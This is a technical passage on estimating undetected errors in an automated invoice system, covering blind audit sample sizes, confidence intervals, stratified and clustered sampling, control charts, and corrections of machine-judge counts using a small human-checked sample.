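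Capture-recapture can work if the auditors check a random sample. Suppose the company draws 12,000 of its 120,000 invoices at random and auditors find 402 errors, 60 of which the system had flagged. The system flagged 600 errors in the full year, so the formula gives an estimate of 600 × 402 / 60 = 4,020 errors in total. If the auditors judge correctly, their list is a random selection of all errors, so errors that are easy for the system to detect are no more likely to be on it than others. This is the recall calculation from the blind audit in another form.

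### Planted errors

The company could alter the amounts in 100 correct records, run its flagging step on them and count how many the step catches. If the step caught 80, and caught real errors at the same rate, the 600 real errors it caught would imply 750 in total. The audit's estimate was 4,020. Such a gap would appear if the planted errors were missing digits and most real errors were subtotals that the system had mistaken for totals.

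Dong planted two kinds of fault in reports of scientific calculations. In 49 reports, the figures disagreed with the results file or the run log. In another 25, the same wrong figure appeared in all three places. A rule-based check that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 of the inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent ones. Someone who had planted only inconsistencies would have concluded that the check never missed. The machine judge flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the result again from the code. These results don't show how common either fault is in real reports.

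People who plant errors can also make unintended ones. The machine judge flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were supposed to be clean, and on inspection 8 of those flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

Planted errors work best as a test of one known danger, particularly a rare one. A sample of 1,500 invoices may well contain none in which a fraudster has changed the supplier's bank account. If the company wants to know whether its system would detect this fraud, planting a few such invoices is probably the only practical way to find out before a real case occurs.

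### Complaints and later outcomes

Waiting for errors to come to light costs nothing extra, and the people who report them have a reason to care. To estimate an error rate from complaints, the company would have to know what share of errors leads to a complaint. That share differs between kinds of error, because overpaid suppliers have little reason to complain. Appeals have the same weakness, because people who wrongly received a benefit rarely appeal. Recent months will also look better than older ones because there has been less time for their errors to be reported.

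Outcomes alone are enough to measure undetected errors when every item eventually has one that settles whether the system was right. If the company's system predicted which customers would pay within 30 days, the accounts would show on day 31 whether each prediction was right, as long as the prediction had not changed how the company treated the customer.

When an outcome takes too long to observe, people measure an earlier one instead. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the example of using hospital readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days. The 30-day result is available two months sooner, but it counts a patient who is readmitted on day 60 as a success. A hospital can estimate how often that happens by following a random sample of patients for the full 90 days.

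### How far the claim holds

Complete double processing also measures undetected errors. If two clerks enter every invoice without seeing each other's work and a third settles the differences, the company will find every error except those that both clerks make in the same way. This amounts to a blind audit of every invoice, so it has no sampling error, but it would require most of the labour that the company bought the system to save. Replacing one clerk with a second model would reduce that labour but bring back the shared mistakes.

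For some tasks, software can also check every answer. In the number puzzles that Feng and colleagues used, a short program can tell whether an expression reaches its target, so nobody has to estimate the error rate. With invoices, software can check that the lines add up to the total, but not that the system read the right lines.

Outside these exceptions, every method above depends on something it can't measure. Estimates from confidence scores depend on how well calibrated the scores are, and estimates from admissions depend on the share of failures that go unadmitted. Label-free estimates depend on how the data have changed. A machine judge's count depends on how often the judge misses an error and how often it objects to a correct item. Capture-recapture, planted errors and complaints depend on whether detected errors resemble undetected ones. The company can find out by drawing passed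 invoices at random and establishing the right answers. It could instead rely on an old measurement, which is reasonable as long as neither the system nor the invoices have changed much.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and shared errors, and Kim and colleagues recommend correcting each judge's results with known answers. Neither recommendation requires the people who supply those answers to work blind. These alternatives need a random sample with reliable answers, and blindness matters only as protection against anchoring.

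## How large the sample must be

The company's auditors found 45 errors in 1,500 passed invoices. Another random sample of 1,500 could easily have contained 38 or 53. The company can calculate in advance how many invoices it needs to read to keep this variation acceptably small.

### The formula

Give each invoice a score of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *p* be the true error rate, so that the average score is also *p*. A wrong invoice comes up with probability *p* and lies 1 − *p* from the average. A right one comes up with probability 1 − *p* and lies *p* from the average. The average squared distance, or variance, is

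*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging *n* independent readings divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's error rate and the true one. In a large sample, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time. The margin of error, which is half the width of the confidence interval, is therefore

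*m* = *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and solving for the sample size gives

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

*n* is the number of invoices to read, *p* is the error rate the company expects, and *m* is the margin it will accept, written as a fraction (0.01 for one percentage point). The value of *z* depends on the confidence level, which is how often intervals built by the same method would contain the true rate. For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96, and for 99% it is about 2.576. The table uses unrounded values of *z* and rounds each sample size up.

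| Confidence level | *p* = 50%, ±5 points | *p* = 50%, ±3 points | *p* = 3%, ±1 point | *p* = 3%, ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 385 | 1,068 | 1,118 | 4,472 |
| 99% | 664 | 1,844 | 1,931 | 7,724 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many readings, because the formula squares *m*. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 73% more.

The formula requires *p*, which the company is running the audit to find out. Virginia Tech's *Behavior of Confidence Intervals for a Proportion* lists prior information as one option. Another is to assume the worst case. The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Precision-Based Sample Size Calculations* notes that *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25, its value at *p* = 50%, so a sample planned for 50% is large enough for any rate. But when errors are rare, that sample is much larger than necessary. For a margin of one point, the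 company would read 9,604 invoices instead of 1,118.

It is better to use last year's rate or read a couple of hundred invoices as a pilot. A poor guess makes the margin wider or narrower than planned, but it doesn't bias the estimate. If the company read 1,118 invoices expecting a 3% error rate and the true rate was 6%, the margin would be about 1.4 percentage points instead of 1.

### Why the number of invoices hardly matters

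The formula contains no term for the 114,000 passed invoices. It treats every reading as independent, whereas auditors never draw the same invoice twice, so each reading slightly reduces what is left to learn. The finite-population correction allows for this. If the basic formula gives *n* and there are *N* invoices to draw from, the company needs only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*)

For a 3% error rate and a margin of one point, the correction gives these sample sizes:

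| Passed invoices | Invoices to read |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 529 |
| 10,000 | 1,006 |
| 114,000 | 1,108 |
| 1,140,000 | 1,117 |

A company ten times as large would have to read nine more invoices. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a set of guidelines for lawyers who search large document collections, also states that once a sample is a small part of the population, only its absolute size affects the sampling error.

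A rule such as "check 1% of everything" is a poor way to set a sample size. A company with 1,000 passed invoices would read ten of them, which is almost useless, and one with 1,140,000 would read 11,400, which is probably more than it needs.

### Why ±5 points is useless for a 3% rate

People often ask for "95% confidence, plus or minus 5%" without considering the rate they want to measure. With an estimated error rate of 3%, that margin gives an interval from −2% to 8%. A negative rate is impossible, and 8% would mean 9,120 wrong invoices, so the company would learn very little.

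For an error rate of 3% and a margin of ±5 points, the formula gives a sample of only 45 invoices. A sample that small contains no errors about a quarter of the time. The familiar sample of 385 has a margin of ±5 points when the rate is 50%. At 3% its margin narrows to about ±1.7 points, but that still leaves a range from 1.3% to 4.7%.

For rare events, McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, recommend setting the margin as a fraction of the rate itself. They suggest a relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5. The company's margin of 0.86 points on a rate of 3% is a relative margin of 0.29, comfortably inside that range. Writing the relative margin as *r*, so that *m* = *rp*, turns the formula into

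*n* = *z*²(1 − *p*)/(*r*²*p*)

Multiplying both sides by *p* gives the number of errors the sample should contain on average, *z*²(1 − *p*)/*r*². When *p* is small, this depends almost entirely on *r*. To estimate an error rate to within a third of its value, auditors need to find about 34 errors, however rare errors are. The sample must therefore grow as the system improves. At a 3% error rate, auditors would find that many in 1,118 invoices, but at 0.3% they would have to read about 11,490.

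### From 45 errors to an interval

For the audit's own result, the margin formula gives 3% ± 0.86 points, or 2.14% to 3.86%. This is the textbook Wald interval, which is reasonable for 45 errors but unreliable for a handful. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that when the true rate is 0.5%, a nominal 95% Wald interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

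One extra item can make many more intervals miss the true rate because the number of errors has to be a whole number. With one error in a sample of 591, the interval ends at 0.5006% and just includes the true rate of 0.5%, but with one error in a sample of 592, it ends at 0.4997% and just misses. About 15% of samples of 592 contain exactly one error, and all of their intervals miss.

The Wald interval also measures its own uncertainty with the estimated rate, so an estimate that is too low by chance comes with a margin that is too small. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each possible true rate *p* with the standard error that belongs to that rate. It keeps every *p* for which the sample's rate *p̂* lies within *z* standard errors:

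|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. For 45 errors in a sample of 1,500, the lower end of the 95% interval is the error rate at which such a sample would contain 45 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would contain 45 or fewer equally rarely. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the U.S. standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a 90% interval from 7.1% to about 40% for four defective units in a sample of twenty.

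For the company's audit, the three methods give similar answers:

| Method | 95% interval | Wrong passed invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 2.14% to 3.86% | 2,440 to 4,400 |
| Wilson | 2.25% to 3.99% | 2,560 to 4,550 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.20% to 3.99% | 2,500 to 4,550 |

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals extend further above 3% than below it, because the rate can't fall below zero but could be far higher than 3%.

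Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples and find little difference between the better methods for larger ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reach a similar conclusion for tests of language models. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They prefer Wilson to Clopper–Pearson, which is usually wider than necessary. A company that must guarantee at least 95% coverage might still choose Clopper–Pearson.

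Another popular method, the bootstrap, draws repeated samples from the audit's results to see how much the estimate varies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, strongly advises against it for fewer than 100 items, after simulations in which its intervals were overconfident almost everywhere. The problem is clearest when an audit finds no errors, because every resample also contains none and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

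If the company only needs to know whether the error rate is below a ceiling, it can use a one-sided limit, which NIST obtains by replacing 1.96 with 1.645 in the Wilson formula. For 45 errors in 1,500, the company could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3.8%. It should choose between a one-sided limit and an interval before seeing the result, or it will be tempted to report whichever looks better.

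### When the sample contains no errors

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that auditors read 300 invoices and find no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 0.99%, so any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. For small rates, this upper limit is close to 3/*n* when auditors find no errors in *n* invoices, which statisticians call the rule of three. Even after a sample of 300 with no errors, as many as 1,140 of the company's passed invoices could still be wrong.

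The rule of three gives a one-sided upper limit, which is lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval. For no errors in a sample of 100, the rule gives 3%, while McGrath and Burke give 3.6% by the Clopper–Pearson method and 3.7% by the Wilson method. Finding one error in a sample of 300 would raise the one-sided limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The same arithmetic shows which kinds of document a sample is likely to include. According to the Future Society/IEEE guidelines, a sample of 400 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of any type that makes up 0.75% of the collection. That share falls to 0.25% for a sample of 1,200 and 0.05% for a sample of 6,000. Each share is three divided by the sample size.

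### Why recall can remain uncertain

A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall, and a narrow interval for the elusion rate can leave a wide one for recall.

ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* demonstrates this with two hypothetical legal searches. Each search discards 100,000 documents, and lawyers read a random 383 of them and find five that are relevant. The elusion rate is therefore between about 0.4% and 3% in both cases, which means that each search missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. The first search had found 30,000 relevant documents and the second only 4,000:

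| Relevant documents found | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 400 to 3,000 | 91% to 99% |
| 4,000 | 400 to 3,000 | 57% to 91% |

The samples were identical, but only the first search clearly performed well. The second may have missed more than 40% of the relevant documents.

ACEDS then derives the sample size from the recall required. If the second search must reach 75% recall, it can miss at most about 1,333 documents (4,000/0.75 − 4,000), which is an elusion rate of 1.33%. With an expected elusion rate of 0.65%, the Wilson formula gives a sample size of 1,078 documents. In the example, reviewers find three relevant documents in that sample, which puts elusion between 0.06% and 0.81% and recall between 83% and 99%.

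Most of that improvement comes from finding fewer misses in the new sample, not from the sample's larger size. If the reviewers had found 14 relevant documents in the 1,078, the same rate as before, the Clopper–Pearson interval for recall would have run from about 65% to 85%. The larger sample would have narrowed the range considerably but still not shown that the search had reached its target.

Estimating recall from one random sample of the whole collection has a related problem, because only the relevant documents in the sample count toward the estimate. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part I)* discusses technology-assisted review (TAR), the use of software to sort legal documents. In its example, reviewers read 383 documents and find 123 relevant ones. The software had found 92 of those, so estimated recall is 75%, with an interval from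 66% to 82%. If only eight of the 383 were relevant and the software had found six, estimated recall would still be 75%, but the interval would run from 35% to 97%.

ACEDS advises lawyers to base decisions on the lower end of such a range, which is sensible. But its reason, that every value in the range is equally likely, is mistaken, because values near the middle fit the sample better than values at the ends.

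The company's 600 caught errors and 2,560 to 4,550 missed ones give a recall between about 12% and 19%, which is precise enough to show that the flag misses most errors. This calculation treats the 600 as exact. If that count is also estimated from a sample, the company has to combine two uncertain counts. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares several ways of doing so. The most accurate one works out a probability distribution for each count, draws many random pairs with one value from each distribution, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting recalls.

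Webber also shows that small samples tend to overstate recall. In one of his examples, a search has found 1,000 relevant documents and left 3,000 among 100,000 discarded ones, so true recall is 25%. With samples of 100 retrieved and 100 discarded documents, the average estimate is 31%. About one in twenty of the samples of discarded documents would contain no relevant ones, giving an estimated recall of 100%. Someone checking their own search therefore has an incentive to take a small sample, unless they also have to report the interval.

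The Future Society/IEEE guidelines recommend sampling between 2,230 and 12,050 documents from the discard pile, with larger samples for collections in which relevant documents are rarer. Even with larger samples, the estimates for those collections are less precise. When at least 10% of documents are relevant, every result the guidelines cover has a margin of 5 points or less. When fewer than 1% are relevant, only half the possible results have a margin of 10 points or less, even with 12,050 documents. These figures exclude results with an estimated recall below 60%, so they wouldn't suit a system like the company's.

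### Reading more where errors are likely

The company can get a smaller margin from the same 1,500 readings if it knows roughly where the errors are. Suppose it divides the passed invoices into two groups by risk, using signs such as a new supplier layout or a confidence score just above the flag's threshold. The higher-risk group has 14,000 invoices, of which 15%, or 2,100, are wrong. The other group has 100,000, of which 1.32%, or 1,320, are wrong. The two groups contain 3,420 errors in total.

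Drawing a separate random sample from each group is called stratified sampling. If the company divided the 1,500 readings in proportion to the size of the groups, 184 would go to the higher-risk one, and the margin would fall only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83 points. Neyman allocation does better. It makes each group's share of the readings proportional to

*N*√(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *N* is the number of invoices in the group and *p* is its expected error rate. The square root is largest when *p* is 50% and close to zero when nearly all invoices are right, because reading another invoice teaches little when the answer is almost certain.

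| Group | Passed invoices | Error rate | *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 14,000 | 15% | 4,999 | 457 |
| Lower risk | 100,000 | 1.32% | 11,413 | 1,043 |

The lower-risk group still gets most of the readings because it is much larger. The margin falls to about 0.73 points. A simple random sample would need about 2,100 readings to reach the same margin.

To estimate the total, the company has to scale up each group separately, as it did with flagged and passed invoices. If it finds 69 errors in the higher-risk sample and 14 in the lower-risk one, the estimates are about 2,114 and 1,342 errors, or 3.0% of passed invoices altogether. Adding the two margins would overstate the uncertainty, because both estimates are unlikely to be off by their full margins in the same direction. The company instead squares the two standard errors (about 234 and 353 invoices),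 adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives 424. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 830 invoices for the total.

The expected rates only determine how many invoices to read in each group, so a bad guess can't bias the result. If both groups turned out to have an error rate of 3%, this division of the readings would give a margin of 0.93 points instead of 0.86, a small loss of precision. Skipping the lower-risk group because it looks safe would be much worse, since the company would then know nothing about 100,000 invoices.

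Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, used a stratified blind review to check labels that a language model had given to tasks in a computer-security test. The model had labelled each task twice, and its two answers agreed on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers who couldn't see the labels checked 90 of these and found two errors. Both were in a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had checked 25. The raw error rate was 2.2%, but weighting each group by its size reduced the estimate to 0.85%.

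Ding and Wu do not treat 0.85% as an upper limit. The reviewers checked only 40 of the 1,134 tasks in the largest group. They found no errors, but by the rule of three up to 7.5% of that group's labels, or about 85 tasks, could be wrong. Checking more tasks in that group would have done more to narrow the overall estimate.

### Errors that come in clusters

Errors in automated systems often share a cause. A supplier changes its template, and the system misreads every invoice from that supplier until someone notices. The company's margin of error remains valid despite such clusters if it draws invoices one at a time, at random, from the full list. The chance of finding a given number of wrong invoices in the sample then depends only on how many there are in total and how many invoices the auditors read. Three thousand errors from one supplier are as likely to produce 45 in the sample as three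 thousand scattered over the year.

This protection disappears if the company samples whole batches. Suppose it finds it easier to pull 30 scanning batches of 50 invoices each. That is still 1,500 readings, but if a batch contains one faulty template, it probably contains several, and the later ones add little information. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*

Here *b* is the number of invoices in a batch, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on invoices in the same batch. *ρ* is 0 if invoices in a batch are no more alike than invoices in general, and 1 if every batch contains only correct invoices or only incorrect ones. Dividing 1,500 by the design effect gives the number of independently drawn invoices that would be equally informative.

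| *ρ* | Design effect | Equivalent independent readings | Margin at a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,500 | ±0.86 points |
| 0.02 | 1.98 | 758 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 254 | ±2.1 points |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | ±6.1 points |

Even a weak correlation between errors in the same batch makes the estimated error rate much less precise, because it applies to every pair of invoices in the batch. Reading every invoice that arrives on a few chosen days causes the same problem, as does counting fields instead of invoices. A bad scan can spoil several fields at once, so ten fields from each of 1,500 invoices are not 15,000 independent readings.

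The company can also use the audit results to calculate how much precision it loses by sampling in batches. Bowyer and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the distances from the average for every pair of items in the same cluster (here, a batch) and adds the products to the variance. If 3% of invoices are wrong, two wrong invoices in one batch contribute 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, whereas a wrong one and a right one contribute about −0.03. Batches with several errors therefore widen the margin of error. But in the paper's simulations with small samples, intervals with this correction still contained the true value less often than they should have, so it is safer to draw invoices individually.

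Drawing invoices individually makes the estimate of total errors more reliable, but the sample can still miss a particular cause. Suppose one faulty template accounts for 0.1% of passed invoices, or 114 of them. The chance that a sample of 1,500 includes none of them is 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the company would have to read about 3,000 invoices.

One example may be enough, since staff can then search the whole year's invoices for the same supplier and layout.

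### How often to repeat the audit

If the company spreads its 1,500 readings over the year, as the British Columbia cancer registry does with its audit, each month has 125 readings and a margin of about ±3 points at a 3% error rate. Four errors in a month would give a Wilson interval of 1.3% to 7.9%. The difference between that month and one with two errors would mostly be due to chance.

Pooling several months makes the estimate more precise. The margin is 1.7 points for three months of data, 1.2 for six and 0.86 for twelve. But pooling hides recent changes. If the rate had been 3% for two months and then jumped to 8%, the three-month average would be only 4.7%. The company can use the pooled figure to estimate its total errors, but it needs another way to detect sudden changes.

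A control chart, which factories use to monitor defects, can provide that warning. It plots each month's error rate against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed, usually three standard errors from the long-run rate. For 125 readings at 3%, the upper limit is 7.6%, so ten or more errors would raise an alarm. If the underlying rate had not changed, this would happen in about one month in 220. The lower limit is below zero, so it is useless. NIST warns that control charts share this fault with the Wald interval because both rely on the same approximation.

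A chart based on so few readings detects only large changes quickly. If the error rate doubled to 6%, the chart would have a 22% chance of raising an alarm in any given month, and the company would wait between four and five months for one on average. If the rate rose to 12%, the monthly chance would be 94%. A company that needs to catch a doubling within a month has to read more than 125 invoices.

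The company also has to decide in advance when to stop reading. If it checked the running estimate every week and ended the audit as soon as the rate looked acceptable, it would tend to stop after a lucky run. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) proves this for a common practice in legal search, in which lawyers stop once estimated recall first reaches a target. In the paper's simplest example, the target is 50% and every document is relevant. With a sample of ten from a very large collection, average recall at the stopping point is only about 45%. The paper presents stopping rules that allow for repeated checks, but the company can avoid the problem by fixing the number of readings at the start.

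A change of model calls for a new audit at once, and the company shouldn't pool results from before and after the change. The old reference judgments are still useful, because the right answer for an invoice doesn't depend on which model processed it. The company can score the new model on invoices that auditors have already read, without having them read any more.

This also allows a more precise comparison than two separate samples. Suppose both versions pass the same 1,500 audited invoices. The new version corrects 20 of the old one's 45 errors but makes 35 new ones, for a total of 60 and an error rate one point higher. With two independent samples, the margin on that difference would be 1.3 points, so the company couldn't tell whether the new version was worse. The paired calculation that Bowyer and colleagues describe uses the difference between the two versions on each item. It gives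 a margin of 0.97 points here, just enough to suggest that the new version really is worse on these invoices. If the two versions flag different invoices, the company also has to include the 300 flagged invoices from its sample and weight the two groups.

The company also needs a fresh sample, because the old invoices don't include layouts that have appeared since, and the comparison isn't fair if engineers used the audited invoices to adjust the new version. About 9,500 invoices pass in a month, few enough for the finite-population correction to matter, so reading 1,001 in the first month would give a margin of one percentage point at a 3% error rate. If the error rate is acceptable, the company can go back to reading 125 a month.

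## Combining a small blind sample with machine checks of every item

To halve the margin on its 3% estimate, the company would have to read 6,000 passed invoices instead of 1,500. A machine judge could check all 114,000 for much less, but its count would be wrong by an unknown amount. The company can estimate that amount by having the judge read the same 1,500 invoices as the auditors and comparing their results. It can then correct the judge's count for the whole year.

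### The difference estimator

Suppose the judge marks 2,280 of the passed invoices as wrong, or 2.0%. In the blind sample it marks 28, and the auditors agree with it about 22 of those:

| | Auditors: wrong | Auditors: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Judge: right | 23 | 1,449 | 1,472 |
| Total | 45 | 1,455 | 1,500 |

The auditors' error rate in the sample is 3.0% and the judge's is 1.87%, so the judge's rate is 1.13 points too low. The company adds that difference to the judge's rate for all passed invoices:

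2.0% + (3.0% − 1.87%) = 3.13%

That is about 3,570 wrong invoices. Statisticians call this method a difference estimator, and it is unbiased however bad the judge is. On average, the judge's rate in a random sample equals its rate on all passed invoices, so those two terms cancel, leaving the rate the auditors would have found by reading them all.

To get the margin, give each sampled invoice a score of +1 if only the auditors called it wrong, −1 if only the judge did, and 0 if they agreed. There are 23 scores of +1 and six of −1, so the variance is

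29/1,500 − (17/1,500)² = 0.0192

The auditors' verdicts alone have a variance of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. Using the judge as well lowers the variance to 0.0192, so the margin is 1.96√(0.0192/1,500), or 0.70 percentage points instead of 0.86. Without the judge, the company would have to read about 2,270 invoices to get the 0.70-point margin. Alternatively, it could use the judge to keep the 0.86-point margin and read only 990.

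The margin shrinks because the judge's verdicts differ from the auditors' on 29 invoices, fewer than the 45 the auditors found wrong. If the judge had caught the same 22 errors but flagged 5% of the correct invoices, its verdicts would have differed on 96 invoices. The margin would then have been 1.27 points, and the company would have done better to use the audit alone.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) extended this approach from averages to other quantities, such as quantiles and regression coefficients, and called the measured correction the "rectifier". A later version, PPI++, protects against bad judges by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. For yes-or-no verdicts there is a simpler calculation, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets out and which, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026),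 is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. The company splits the invoices by the judge's verdict and applies the auditors' error rate to each group:

| Judge's verdict | Passed invoices | Auditors' error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,280 | 22/28 = 78.6% | 1,791 |
| Right | 111,720 | 23/1,472 = 1.56% | 1,746 |

The total is 3,537 errors, or 3.10%, with a margin of 0.68 points. The calculation is the same as Begg and Greenes' correction for verification bias, with the judge in place of the scan. With the judge that objects too often, the margin would be 0.82 points, still slightly smaller than with no judge.

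More machine reading can't replace the auditors, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from their having read only 1,500 invoices. If the judge had read a random 20,000 passed invoices instead of all 114,000, the margin would have grown only from 0.70 to 0.73 points. Even if the auditors and the judge had agreed on all 1,500, the rule of three would still allow for disagreement on up to 0.2% of passed invoices, or 228.

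The auditors also have to be blind to the judge's verdicts. If seeing the verdicts led them to approve ten of the 23 errors that the judge missed, they would report 35 errors, and the estimate would fall to 2.47%. The margin would also shrink to 0.57 points because there would be fewer disagreements, so the estimate would look more precise even though it was worse. Something similar would happen if engineers adjusted the judge's instructions using the audited invoices, since the judge would then agree with the auditors more often in the sample than elsewhere.

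### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An older method corrects the judge's count using its error rates. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to machine judges. Let *e* be the true error rate among passed invoices, *h* the judge's hit rate (the share of wrong invoices it marks) and *f* its false-alarm rate (the share of correct invoices it marks). The share of all passed invoices that it marks, *q*, is then

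*q* = *he* + *f*(1 − *e*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for *e*:

*e* = (*q* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*)

In the blind sample, *h* is 22/45, or 48.9%, and *f* is 6/1,455, or 0.41%. With *q* at 2.0%, the formula gives an estimate that 3.28% of invoices, or about 3,730, are wrong.

This is higher than the difference estimator's 3.13% because the two methods adjust for the same small gap differently. The judge marked 2.0% of all passed invoices but only 1.87% of the sample, which suggests that the sample contained slightly fewer errors than usual. The difference estimator adds this gap of 0.13 points to the auditors' 3.0%. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides the gap by *h* − *f*, about 0.48, before adding it, because the judge catches only half of the errors.

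That division also magnifies chance errors in the two rates, and the hit rate comes from only 45 invoices. The margin is about 1.2 points, wider than the 0.86 points the auditors got without the judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports the same weakness. When *h* − *f* was about 0.44, Rogan–Gladen intervals were nine times as wide as those from the paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's numerical scores.

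So the formula is a poor choice for the company's own audit. Its advantage is that the company could measure the two rates once and reuse them, whereas the difference estimator needs a new human sample from each set of invoices. Reuse can work if only the frequency of errors changes. In a simulation in *Causal Judge Evaluation* where the share of positive cases differed between the calibration and test data, Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average, while the calibrated scores were off by as much as 0.14. But the judge's hit and false-alarm rates may also change, and the formula assumes that they stay the same.

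### Borrowed error rates

The 600 errors that staff have already found in flagged invoices are probably easier to see than the errors in passed invoices, so measuring the judge's hit rate on them would overstate how well it detects errors in passed invoices. If the judge caught 80% of the 600, the formula would give an error rate of 2.0% among passed invoices instead of 3.3%, lowering the estimate by nearly 1,500 errors.

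Rates from another period can be just as misleading. Suppose a new supplier layout raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 0.41% to 1.0% next year, but the judge still marks 2.0% of passed invoices and catches the same share of errors. The true error rate would then be 2.1%, but using this year's rates would give an estimate of 3.3%.

When errors are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can greatly affect the estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of review comments were similar. Its classifier had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of 94 other pairs similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If the classifier called less than 3.2% of a group similar, the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero. The company's 2.0% would also have become zero. But with three false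 alarms in 94 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals but acknowledge assuming that the classifier performed equally well on all the pairs.

In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a machine judge found no defects in a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When *q* is zero, the formula can't give a positive answer, whatever the hit rate. For cases where the judge did report defects, the paper suggests, as a rough illustration only, that the true number might be three to six times as high. The hit rate of about 20% was for patterns of defects, while the judge's reports counted individual turns in a conversation. The difference estimator still works when the judge marks nothing, because it then returns the auditors' own rate.

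### The methods in use

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Each day its system draws a random sample for each policy area, typically of 10,000 to 100,000 items. Widely viewed and risky-looking items have a higher chance of selection, and the estimate gives them correspondingly less weight. In three policy areas, using risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. A language model then labels the items at about 5% of the cost of human review. Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate.

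Pinterest monitors the model's hit and false-alarm rates, partly by sending a random subsample of each day's items to people, rather than applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to its main figure. Dobi and colleagues don't say whether those people see the model's label first. They report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human agents' on test sets labelled by experts, but even a small false-alarm rate could distort a figure for rare events. Pinterest keeps its real rates confidential, but if 0.5% of views were violations and the model caught 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the dashboard would show 1.4%. If violations then halved, the dashboard figure would fall by only 15%. When the error rates are stable, the dashboard therefore reliably shows whether violations are rising or falling, but not by how much.

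Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) did apply the correction in *SALUS*, which estimates how many official answers are wrong in BIRD, a test in which AI systems turn 1,534 questions into database queries. Their program, also called SALUS, compares each official answer with queries written by four language models, and it flagged 42.8% of the answers. Two doctoral students independently checked a random 200 answers, and professors settled their disagreements. This check found 68 errors. The program's reported precision and recall imply that it had caught 62 of them and wrongly flagged 15 of the other 132 answers. Correcting for these missed errors and false flags lowered the estimated error rate to about 39%, with an interval from 33% to 45%.

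The difference estimator would have been more precise here, with a margin of about 4.4 points instead of 6. People found errors in 34% of the sample and SALUS flagged 38.5% of it, so the estimate would have been 42.8 + (34 − 38.5) = 38.3%.

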